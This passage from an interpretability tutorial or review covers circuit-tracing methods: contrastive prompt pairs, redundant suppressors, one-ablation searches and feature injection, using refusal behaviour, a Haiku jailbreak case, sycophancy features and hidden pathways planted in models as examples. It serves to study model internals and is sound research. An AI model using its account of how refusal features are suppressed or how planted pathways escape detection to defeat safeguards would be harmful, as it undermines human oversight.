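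Researchers usually try to limit such differences by matching the prompts closely. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the facts or rules that bear on one step of an argument and keeps the format and length the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) shows that poorly matched prompts can make a method fail. It looks for features that are more specific to sycophantic answers (those that flatter or agree with the user) than to contrasting prompts. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions, and when the contrasting text came from Wikipedia or general web pages, the method failed completely because it could no longer separate sycophancy from the question format.

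Even careful pairs can give different results when rephrased. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when the researchers patched it on another. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because the task can be phrased in endless ways.

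But two circuits can look different and do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a single task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency. A circuit found with one group of tokens still generally worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for protein models, where switching between four ways of constructing the alternative input changed the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism.

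Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model works differently on different prompts. A better test is to try the circuit found with one set of pairs on another set. The reversed verb preference shows a circuit failing that test, though it is only one case. These studies of language models compare connections between attention heads and MLP layers, and Makou and colleagues say that their result does not extend to features inside those components. Two phrasings might use the same attention heads while silencing different features.

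### Redundant suppressors and the direction of patching

A suppressor can still go undetected with a well-chosen pair if another suppressor has the same effect. For example, the toy network could have a second suppressor, T, with the same connection to R, so that $h_R = D - 2S - 2T$. S and T are both 4 on the answering prompt and both 0 on the refusing prompt.

| Starting run | Change | Preactivation of R | Refusal logit |
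|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | None | −11 | 0 |
| Answering | Remove S | −3 | 0 |
| Answering | Remove T | −3 | 0 |
| Answering | Remove both | 5 | 6 |
| Refusing | None | 5 | 6 |
| Refusing | Insert S | −3 | 0 |
| Refusing | Insert T | −3 | 0 |

An experimenter who removes one suppressor at a time from the answering run would conclude that neither matters, but inserting them one at a time into the refusing run would show that both do. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure noising, which tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and the second denoising, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

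S and T form an OR gate, since either can silence R. An AND gate requires every input, so the effects of inserting and removing an input are reversed. The specific refusal features in the Haiku jailbreak may work this way, because they seem to need both a dangerous object and a request for instructions. Inserting one of these inputs when both are missing would then have no effect, while removing either when both are present would stop the refusal.

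*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined what this means for automated methods, most of which use noising. It showed that noising recovers complete AND gates but at best part of an OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse. Simple gradient estimates do worst, missing OR gates entirely when used with noising and AND gates when used with denoising. The zero gradient for S in the toy network is a similar failure, although it occurs even with a single suppressor.

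To solve this, they patch in both directions. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, and those found only by denoising belong to OR gates. Connections found by both belong to what they call ADDER gates, where the inputs contribute separately to a sum. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits found this way varied less between random seeds, and removing them from the model did more damage. In one task they examined closely, the inputs to OR gates almost always performed the same function, as S and T do.

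The classification works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If one returns many more, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR gates. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than those from noising alone. Their circuits add the redundant parts, which a circuit can work without.

Backups are harder to find. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes cases where one cause prevents another from acting, so that removing the first lets the second act. Some attention heads in language models behave this way. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% to detect.

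Suppose that S has a perfect backup, T, which is inactive on the answering prompt and turns on only if S fails. Removing S then has no effect, because T takes over and R stays inactive. Inserting S into the refusing run would still reveal S's effect. But T is itself an inactive feature, and if it is inactive on the refusing prompt too, neither intervention attributes any effect to it.

### Whether a pair assumes its own answer

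A critic could object that contrastive pairs can only confirm a hypothesis, not discover the cause, if an analyst must know the cause before writing the second prompt. The researchers would not have invented the name Michael Batkin unless they already suspected that recognising a name mattered.

However, choosing a prompt pair defines the question without answering it. The Batkin prompt changes "Why did the model say basketball?" to "Why did it say basketball when it would have apologised for an unknown name?" Researchers still have to find which features are responsible, and whether they suppress an apology or fail to produce one. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues used the same "indeed" and "not" pairs to look for two competing mechanisms, and found evidence of both.

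Some such question is unavoidable, since single-run methods also rely on a comparison, usually an unstated one with zero.

Contrastive pairs answer only part of the objection. They can reveal an unexpected cause of an alternative behaviour, but the analyst must first think of that behaviour and find a prompt that produces it. Someone who never considers that a model might have refused will not look for a refusal to compare.

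### Checks on a result from pairs

The simplest check is whether the alternative prompt changes the model's behaviour. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in closing parentheses, kept an alternative prompt only if the model then scored the alternative's answer above the original answer. This check also avoids a problem with a common measure of circuits, the share of the change in output that a circuit reproduces. Calculating that share means dividing by the change, so the result is meaningless when the change is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found a prompt whose error on such a measure was as high as 20, where 0 is perfect, although most prompts from the same template scored well. They attribute such extremes mainly to small denominators, not to bad circuits.

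Using many pairs helps separate the difference of interest from accidental ones. If only some of the known names belong to athletes, sport features will not differ consistently between known and unknown names. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also suggest making the prompts symmetric. If the questions are about which of two animals is bigger, adding versions about which is smaller cancels out any general preference for one animal's name.

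But averaging can also hide a real effect that is positive on some pairs and negative on others, and it can understate the effects of sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If refusals are split among specific features in the same way, each feature may be suppressed on only a few pairs and so have a low average. An analyst may need to group related features before averaging, which brings back some of the judgement that using many pairs was meant to remove.

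Held-out pairs test whether a finding applies beyond the examples that produced it. Marks and colleagues evaluated their circuits this way, and "Failure by Interference" built its test pairs by the same rule as its original ones. A shared benchmark can also fix the pairs in advance, so nobody can improve a score by choosing favourable alternatives. "Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task" (2025) describes a benchmark that assigns a fixed alternative to each training, validation and test example. Because circuits can depend strongly on the template, new pairs from the same template are a weak test, and pairs with different wording are more informative.

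Testing the whole procedure on a case with a known answer also helps. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. Their method detected the difference in those six, which makes its failure to find a difference between rare and common tokens more convincing.

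## Adding inactive features to a graph and searching for candidates

Once an analyst has a candidate, such as one of the "can't answer" features that the Batkin prompt revealed, circuit tracing can help explain why it stayed inactive. The analyst traces back from the inactive feature, as the software normally does from a logit. This works even though the feature's activation is zero, because an arrow into a feature depends on the activation of its source.

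### Explaining a preactivation

In the toy network, R has an activation of 0 but a preactivation of −3. The arrows into it are

$$A_{D \to R} = 5 \times 1 = +5, \qquad A_{S \to R} = 4 \times (-2) = -8, \qquad h_R = 5 - 8 = -3.$$

This sum is exact whether or not R is active, because everything before the threshold is linear. It shows that D was exciting R but S outweighed D. Computing it takes one more backward pass.

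The bias and the threshold affect how to read the sum. Many dictionaries add a bias to each preactivation. If R had a bias of −1, its preactivation would be −4, although the arrows from D and S would still add up to −3. The analyst has to list the bias separately because it is the same on every prompt. The threshold determines how far the preactivation must rise for R to activate. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 and no bias, R falls short by 3.5. Removing a source that contributes −3.2 would raise the preactivation only to 0.2, leaving R inactive, while removing S would raise it to 5.

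The arrows represent only direct contributions, with attention frozen. If S also excited D, removing S would lower D, and R would rise by less than 8. The sum also doesn't show whether R's inactivity affected the output. R's own arrow to the refusal logit is still zero, so testing this requires a separate experiment, usually one that forces R on.

### A suppressor in an image generator

*DifFRACT*, which applied circuit tracing to image generators in June 2026, traces preactivations partly because a preactivation "remains informative even when the feature is inactive". The main model it studies, FLUX.1[schnell], turns noise into a picture in four steps. It processes the prompt and the image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature at one step. The paper combines the biases and other constants into a single number and leaves it out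 of the graph, so the arrows add up to the preactivation minus that number.

Even when the sum is exact, features may explain only part of the total. In the pruned graphs, features accounted for only 46% of the total for targets in the image stream, and error terms for 30%. For targets in the text stream, features accounted for 84%.

In the graph of a cat feature, the researchers found a text feature that responds most strongly to the word "dog" and has many negative outgoing arrows. It is active on dog prompts, where it lowers the preactivations of cat features. They suspected it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they wrote dog and cat versions of 12 scenes and generated three images per prompt. They then multiplied the activations of selected features by negative numbers.

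| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | Cat removed in 32 of 36 images |
| Dog | Suppressor × −60 | Cat appears in none of 36 |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | Dog removed in 29 of 36; cat appears in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | Cat appears in 13 of 36 |

Three annotators compared each altered image with the unaltered image from the same random seed. They answered a fixed question without knowing which intervention had produced the altered image, and the table gives their majority answer. A vision-language model that repeated the task agreed with individual annotators about as often (87%) as they agreed with one another (85%).

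The labels therefore seem reliable, but the last two rows differ in both the suppressor and the strength applied to the dog features, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing the dog features alone at −20 would have separated their effects.

The interventions also did far more than remove the suppression. Multiplying S by −30 in the toy network would change its contribution to R from −8 to +240, whereas deleting S would change it only to 0. The 13 cats are therefore stronger evidence that the reversed connection can help produce a cat than that the connection, at its normal strength, kept cats out. The second row is also ambiguous, because the researchers expected no cats there while other features still represented the dog, but a feature with no influence on cats would have given the same result.

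A larger experiment tested whether these graphs identify useful sources. Asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. According to the graph of a red feature, this happens because features on the words "stop sign" excite the red feature more than features for "white" inhibit it. Across eight prompts of this kind, suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in 56.2% of images. Also suppressing three sources chosen from the graph raised this to 82.1%. Using three features that tend to be active together with the red feature, instead of the graph's three sources, gave 76.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. These features destroyed the object more often, in 21.7% of images compared with 13.8%, but when the vision-language model did the labelling, the gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

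### Searching without a hypothesis

*DifFRACT* found features worth tracing by comparing prompts and browsing the dictionary, inspecting roughly 2,000 features. An analyst who has tens of millions of inactive features and doesn't know which alternative behaviour to look for needs a more systematic method.

Ameisen and colleagues suggested removing active features and looking for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. They offered this as a possibility and did not report trying it. The procedure might look like this:

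1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features.
2. Set one of them to zero, run the model onward, and record every feature that becomes active.
3. Restore the feature and repeat with the next one.
4. Check which of the newly active features affect the output.

In the toy network, removing D lowers R's preactivation to −8 and removing S raises it to 5, so the search finds both R and its suppressor, S. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues could run this search, because its intervention function returns the new feature activations along with the new logits.

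With the largest Haiku dictionary, a ten-token prompt would need about 2,350 runs, one for each active feature. Checking up to 300 million inactive features after each run would take about 700 billion checks. The real number is lower because a feature can affect only later layers, at its own position or later ones. This much computation seems feasible for one important short prompt, but a 1,000-token prompt would need about 235,000 runs, each on a text 100 times as long.

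The arrows may be enough to predict, without running the model again, whether removing a source will activate a feature. With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of removing a source is to subtract the value of its arrow to a target from the target's preactivation. For R, that gives −3 − (−8) = 5, so R should become active.

### The closest test so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of the full procedure on a transcoder. The closest work, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), measured how removing one feature changes the active features one layer later in small models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Most of the dictionaries were TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, typically 16 out of 32,768, instead of applying a threshold.

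Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, so a search for newly active features alone would return a very long list. Part of the reason is that the TopK rule limits how many features can be active. A feature can become active because another has dropped out, even if nothing was suppressing it. But in a pair of dictionaries with an ordinary ReLU, removing a feature still moved at least one other feature across zero in 69% of cases. Those crossings accounted for only 5% of the total squared change in activations.

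Li also tested a version of the shortcut that predicts a new score for every feature in the next layer and then reapplies the TopK rule. Of the features it predicted would become active, 80% to 90% did, and it found 82% to 92% of those that became active. However, it was slower than rerunning the layer. On a data-centre GPU, predicting the effects of 48 ablations took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the layer for all 48 took 2.9. The predictions were also less accurate when several features were removed at once.

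The features with the largest predicted rise in score almost always stayed below the activation threshold. R is different because S suppresses it strongly, and removing S takes it well past the threshold. If transcoders behave like these autoencoders, a one-ablation search will return many features that had only just missed the threshold, and features like R may be rare among them.

### Features that wake without affecting the output

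Suppose the toy network also has an inactive feature F with preactivation $h_F = 1 - 0.5S$ and no connection to either logit.

| Feature | Preactivation with S | Preactivation without S | Effect on refusal logit when S is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | −3 | 5 | +6 |
| F | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A single ablation would activate either feature, but only R affects the answer. One way to tell them apart is to run the model twice with S removed, letting the feature respond in the first run and holding it at zero in the second. For R, the refusal logit is 6 in the first run and 0 in the second, while for F the output is the same in both.

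Features like F may be common. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li found that newly active features accounted for only 8% of an ablation's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form. Li also inserted the predicted activations into the model to test how well they reproduced that effect. Predictions that updated the set of active features had an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for predictions that kept the original set. Assuming no effect at all gave an error of 0.237, which is lower than the error with the updated set.

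This happened because a feature that crosses the cutoff jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value, even if the model's activity has barely changed. The dictionary's error term shifts the other way and cancels most of the jump, but Li's inserted activations did not include this shift. Some newly active features may therefore reflect how the dictionary divides up the activity rather than a change in the model's computation. JumpReLU features also jump at their threshold, so transcoders could have the same problem, though Li tested only one task and one pair of dictionaries.

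The two-run check does not fully solve this. Holding a newly active feature at zero subtracts its output from the model but leaves in place the error term that was cancelling it. The model's output could then change even though the feature and its error term together had no net effect.

### When suppressors share the work

The search misses R in the version of the toy network with two suppressors, S and T, because removing either one leaves R's preactivation at −3, still below zero. Tracing R's preactivation (5 − 8 − 8 = −11) would reveal both suppressors, but an analyst would have to think of R first.

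Shared suppression may be common in large dictionaries, which tend to split a concept among several specific features. Ameisen and colleagues found that features seem to become more specific as the dictionary grows. If a dictionary split S into eight features that each contributed −1, removing any one of them would raise R only from −3 to −2. A larger dictionary could therefore make the search less sensitive and require more computation.

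Testing every pair of features on the ten-token prompt would take about 2.8 million runs, and testing every group of three would take about 2.2 billion. An analyst could instead remove groups of similar features together, but may miss important combinations.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had a similar problem when they checked whether a circuit of 26 attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 small was complete. They wanted to compare how the circuit and the full model behaved after removing the same heads from both, but there were too many possible sets of heads to try them all. Tests with random sets and groups of similar heads suggested the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which picked heads one by one to make the difference between the circuit and the full model as large as possible, found sets where that difference reached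 87% of the model's original preference for the right answer. These sets usually mixed heads of different kinds and were hard to interpret.

A greedy search could find R if it followed preactivations instead of activations, since removing S raises R's preactivation from −11 to −3. It would need some way to choose among the many preactivations that rise at the same time. A search could also add up only the positive contributions to each inactive feature. R receives +5, so it would be active if all its suppressors were removed. But this test would also pick out features whose inputs cancel by accident, as in the small networks of Hamblin and colleagues.

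None of these searches would find a feature that is inactive because it lacks positive input, as seems to have happened in the Haiku jailbreak. Removing something else would not supply the missing input.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best evidence that removing one component can activate another comes from attention heads. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified three heads that copy the name to the output. When they replaced all three heads' outputs with their averages over sentences containing unrelated names, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They called the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

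Four of the eight backup heads already closely resembled the main heads before the ablation, and two others copied both names. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also report that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. The backup heads are therefore better described as less active on this task than as dormant.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation after removing a whole attention layer from models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the full explanation.

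*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced the compensation in the Mary and John task to changes in attention. The main heads normally make the backup heads attend less to the name and make two "negative" heads attend to it more. Negative heads lower the score of any name they attend to. When the main heads are removed, the backup heads attend more to the name and the negative heads attend less. The two negative heads were already active, and the weakening of their effect accounted for 39% of the compensation. Since both changes depend on attention, an attribution graph would not show them, and a one-ablation search would also miss them if it kept attention frozen.

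Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found that repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Some of it came from neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output and cancelled less once the head was removed. Possibly 30% came from normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains.

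The same scaling could produce false candidates in a one-ablation search. A feature with a threshold of 0.5 and a preactivation of 0.495 would become active if normalisation scaled everything up by 2%, even though nothing had been suppressing it. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing normalisation during an ablation or not replacing with zero, which changes the vector's length most.

If T is a backup that activates only when S is removed, a single-run graph and many prompt pairs would miss it. The search would find T but not R. To find R, the analyst would have to keep S at zero and run a second search that removes T. Doing this for every ablation that activates something would multiply the number of searches, because most ablations in Li's experiments activated something.

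## Injecting a feature that is absent

A researcher can test whether a feature's inactivity affected the output by injecting the feature, which means setting it to a positive value and running the rest of the model from there. If the model then refuses a request it had answered, the feature would have been enough to produce a refusal. This is weaker than showing that the model answered *because* the feature was inactive. The forced value can also push the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

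### The procedure

The experimenter starts with a candidate feature, usually from a comparison of prompts, and picks the token position where it might have been active. The dictionary determines the layer. There, the experimenter changes the model's activity $x$ to

$$x + (v - a_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder vector, $a_j$ is its current activation and $v$ is the value to force. For an inactive feature $a_j$ is zero, so the model receives an extra $v\,d_j$. With a cross-layer transcoder, the experimenter has to add the feature's decoder vectors for the later layers too.

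The strength, $v$, is the hardest choice. Some papers give it as a multiple of the feature's activation on another prompt, and others as the length of the added vector. The length is easier to judge because readers can compare it with the length of the residual stream. A strong injection also weakens every other feature, because the next normalisation step scales the lengthened stream back down. If the added vector is twice as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the sum is $\sqrt{1 + 4} \approx 2.24$ times as long as the original, and everything else in the stream reaches the next layer at about 45% of its usual size.

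The experimenter also chooses whether to freeze attention or let it change in response to the injection. With attention frozen, the injection tests only the routes that an attribution graph contains. In the jailbreak case, the injection restored Haiku's refusal only when attention could change.

Recording downstream features as well as the output helps show how the injection changed the output. If injecting a feature for a dangerous object causes a refusal without activating any feature for harmful requests, the refusal probably came about in an unusual way.

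### What a restored refusal proves

In the toy network, R is inactive on prompt A because the suppressor S outweighs the default D. On prompt B, D and S are both zero and R has no input. We can add an unrelated feature, U, which responds to recipes and is inactive on both prompts. U happens to have a weight of 1.5 to the refusal logit. The answer logit is 4 throughout.

| Prompt | Injection | Refusal logit | Output |
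|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | Answers |
| A | R = 5 | 6 | Refuses |
| A | U = 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| B | R = 5 | 6 | Refuses |

All three injections produce the same refusal, but something had suppressed the injected feature only in the first. The absence of a recipe feature does not explain the answer to prompt A. R's absence is also a poor explanation of the answer to prompt B, because nothing in the request called for a refusal.

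To explain the network's answer with a successful injection, a researcher needs two more findings. The first is that a realistic alternative to the prompt would have activated the feature strongly enough to change the answer. R must exceed 3.33 for the refusal logit to pass 4. If R reaches only 2 on the closest request that the network refuses, the refusal logit there is 2.4, and something other than R must be responsible for that refusal. Injecting R at 5 would still flip the answer on prompt A, but it would be little evidence of why the network gave that answer.

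The other finding is an identifiable cause of the feature's inactivity. On prompt A, removing S raises R to 5 without injection, while U stays at zero. On prompt B, S is already zero, so removing it has no effect. In a case like the Haiku jailbreak, where the feature seems to have lacked an input, the researcher would need to supply that input and check whether the feature activates.

A failed injection is also inconclusive. The feature may need another absent feature to have an effect, or the experimenter may have added it at the wrong position.

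### Known and unknown names in Gemma

The best evidence outside Claude comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of Google's open Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models for facts about named basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four types of name. The two best candidates resemble Haiku's "known entity" and "unknown name" features.

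The researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. They injected features at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. For comparison, they also injected ten random features at the same layer and strength. The unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every type of name, and it made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. The known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, it led the model to invent an answer about a player who does not exist. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

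They also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The injection showed that the direction can produce a refusal, and the edit suggests that the model relies on it for many of its ordinary refusals. Neither experiment identifies what keeps the feature inactive when the name is Michael Jordan, so the study supports only part of an explanation like the one for Haiku.

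Some of the effect seems to pass through attention. Certain heads in the later layers retrieve facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to that token more for known names than for unknown ones. Injecting the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, while injecting the known-name feature increased it.

Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector and probably far more than one feature would ordinarily contribute. They also published the model's replies at other strengths when asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born. At 0 and 100 the model named Germany. At 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, so a refusal appeared at most half the strength used in the main experiments. At 500 it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, and from 800 it got the name wrong.

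An informal follow-up in 2026 used transcoders on the base version of the same model, which has had no chat training and does not refuse by default. The experimenter took all 4,697 features that were active on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not on the same sentence about Michael Batkin, and injected them into the Batkin sentence. The injection strengths below are multiples of the features' values on the Jordan sentence.

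| Strength | Probability of "basketball" | Likeliest next word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |
| 10× | 0.6% | course |

The useful range was narrower in Arabic. At 1×, the features for Jordan raised the probability of the Arabic word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but at 2× it fell to 5.2%. At 3× and above, the most likely words included German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch ones. The range also varied by name, and features for the Eiffel Tower still worked at 2× in Arabic.

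The follow-up is better evidence about strength than about how the model recognises names. The 4,697 features include whatever links Jordan to basketball, so injecting them transfers the answer along with any signal that the name is familiar. Removing them from the Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but so did a control that removed the same number of random features.

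### Strength changes what a feature does

Researchers also inject a feature to confirm its label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) showed that the result can depend on the injection strength. One of their features in Qwen3-1.7B responds most to disclaimers in which the model writes that it has no thoughts or emotions. They added or subtracted the feature's direction while asking the model about itself. Residual stream vectors at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

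| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature reduced disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model often switched to a contemplative voice and wrote about pondering the nature of thought. An experimenter who tried only one value would conclude that the feature causes disclaimers if that value was −1000, or prevents them if it was +1000.

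Injection at +500 also degraded the text, although a standard check for very short answers and looping words or characters flagged none of the 96 answers. Only 12 passed a stricter check, which requires varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without the injection. But injection can have a strong effect without breaking the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a feature added at less than a third of the stream's length brought its vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers to unrelated requests, such as recipes, and 83% of the answers passed the stricter check.

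Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested whether random directions would have the same effect. Subtracting three related features together made Qwen fill 7 of 72 answers, including recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, with meaningless codes. With random directions that changed the stream's length and angle by about the same amount, this happened in 6 of 2,400 answers. The codes therefore depended on which features the researchers subtracted, and not only on the size of the change. The random directions still cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

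A chat model that refuses by default might also refuse when an injection merely disrupts its other features. A refusal after a strong injection is therefore weak evidence that the injected feature specifically causes refusals, unless injecting random directions of the same size fails to produce one.

The sizes of the changes also have to match when comparing a group of features with a single feature. Adding the three features together at +500 put philosophical words into 32 of 36 answers to unrelated requests, while adding one of them at +500 did so in none of 45. But the combined change was almost twice as large. Doubling the strength of the single feature put the words into 25 of 45 answers, so much of the original difference came from size.

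### A feature that predicts the answer but hardly affects it

Injection can also rule out candidates. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, studied prompts containing a false statement about a country's customs. Some answers follow the statement and others resist it. In Qwen-3.5-27B, a single feature predicted which kind of answer the model would give with an AUROC of at least 0.83. At one layer, it was active on 89% of the answers that resisted and 37% of those that did not. An analyst comparing the two kinds of answer could easily conclude that the model followed a false statement because this feature was inactive.

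The test used 200 prompts and forced the feature on while the model wrote its answer, first at a high value from the feature's observed range, then at three times that value.

| Intervention | Resisting feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| On | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| On, 3× | 49.5% | 44.8% |

The figures are the share of answers that resisted, which was 46.2% without any intervention. Turning the feature on changed whether the answer resisted in about three cases in a hundred. The gap between this feature and the random one widens from 3.5 points to 4.8 at the higher strength (the paper's own paired figures), but only because the random feature did worse. The interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so the injections did affect the output.

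Arif and colleagues had much more success intervening at an earlier layer. Erasing the false statement from the residual stream before layer 24 of 64 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%. They conclude that by the layers where the feature appears, many directions carry the decision, and the feature mostly reflects it. A feature can therefore be absent whenever a behaviour is absent and still explain very little of that behaviour.

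### Success through the wrong pathway

Even a clean, specific effect can mislead if the intervention creates a route to the output that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this for patches along a single direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. On input $x$, the hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

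Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units replaces only the part of the hidden state that lies along that direction. Here is the result of patching from input 3 into input 1:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, patched from input 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

$h_3$ carries the input, and the patch does not change $h_3$. The patch still makes the network behave as if its input were 3, so the direction seems to carry the input. This happens because the patch transfers the difference in the disconnected first unit to the dormant second one.

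The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John. An optimiser found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When the part of the direction that cannot reach the output was removed, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same test weakened the effect of a direction in the residual stream much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

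Researchers disagree about whether the first kind of result should be called an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their three-unit network the labels are partly a choice, because rotating the hidden units would make the "wrong" direction the one that carries the input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a reply arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. They may be meaningful for someone who wants to control the model, but explaining why the model gave an answer requires knowing the route it took on that prompt.

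The GPT-2 result suggests a check for injections. If forcing one feature restores a refusal, copying the whole residual stream at that layer and position from a prompt that the model refuses should usually restore it too. If it does not, the injection may be restoring the refusal through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses. A difference in effect size alone does not show this, because the residual-stream direction that passed the test also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream (123.6%).

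Strong injections can also push a network into internal states outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions do this. It can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it was not in a small example where one unit computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero on all four natural inputs. Adding the average difference between two classes to the input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit rises to 0.5 and flips the classification by itself, although it plays no part in how the network classifies natural inputs.

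Grant and colleagues say such departures seem possible in the Haiku experiments, which used multipliers of up to 15. They add that an intervention can appear harmless in one context but change the output in another.

### How common is the problem?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had relied on them.

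An intervention's distance from the model's natural states did not reveal whether it worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance, because the interventions that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than those that did not. Keeping an injection small therefore does not guarantee that it works in the normal way.

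A better test is to repeat the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts that lead to the same output, then measure how much of the effect disappears. This test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual (0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models).

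In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. This is reassuring, particularly because some interventions were up to five times the natural difference between two kinds of prompt. But the test would have missed nearly all pathways made of unusual combinations, and it did not cover routes through attention or tasks involving refusals.

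Interventions chosen by an optimiser were much worse. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained a search for an effective direction on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, and 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. Injecting thousands of inactive features and keeping whichever one restores a refusal also selects for whatever works, so it may have the same weakness. A safer candidate is a feature chosen beforehand because it is active when the model refuses a similar request.

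### A protocol for injection

These results suggest the following order of work for a feature that might have produced a refusal.

1. Find the natural range. Run the model on realistic prompts that it refuses and record the feature's activation at the corresponding position. Use the highest of these values as the upper limit for the main test. In the toy network, this is 5.
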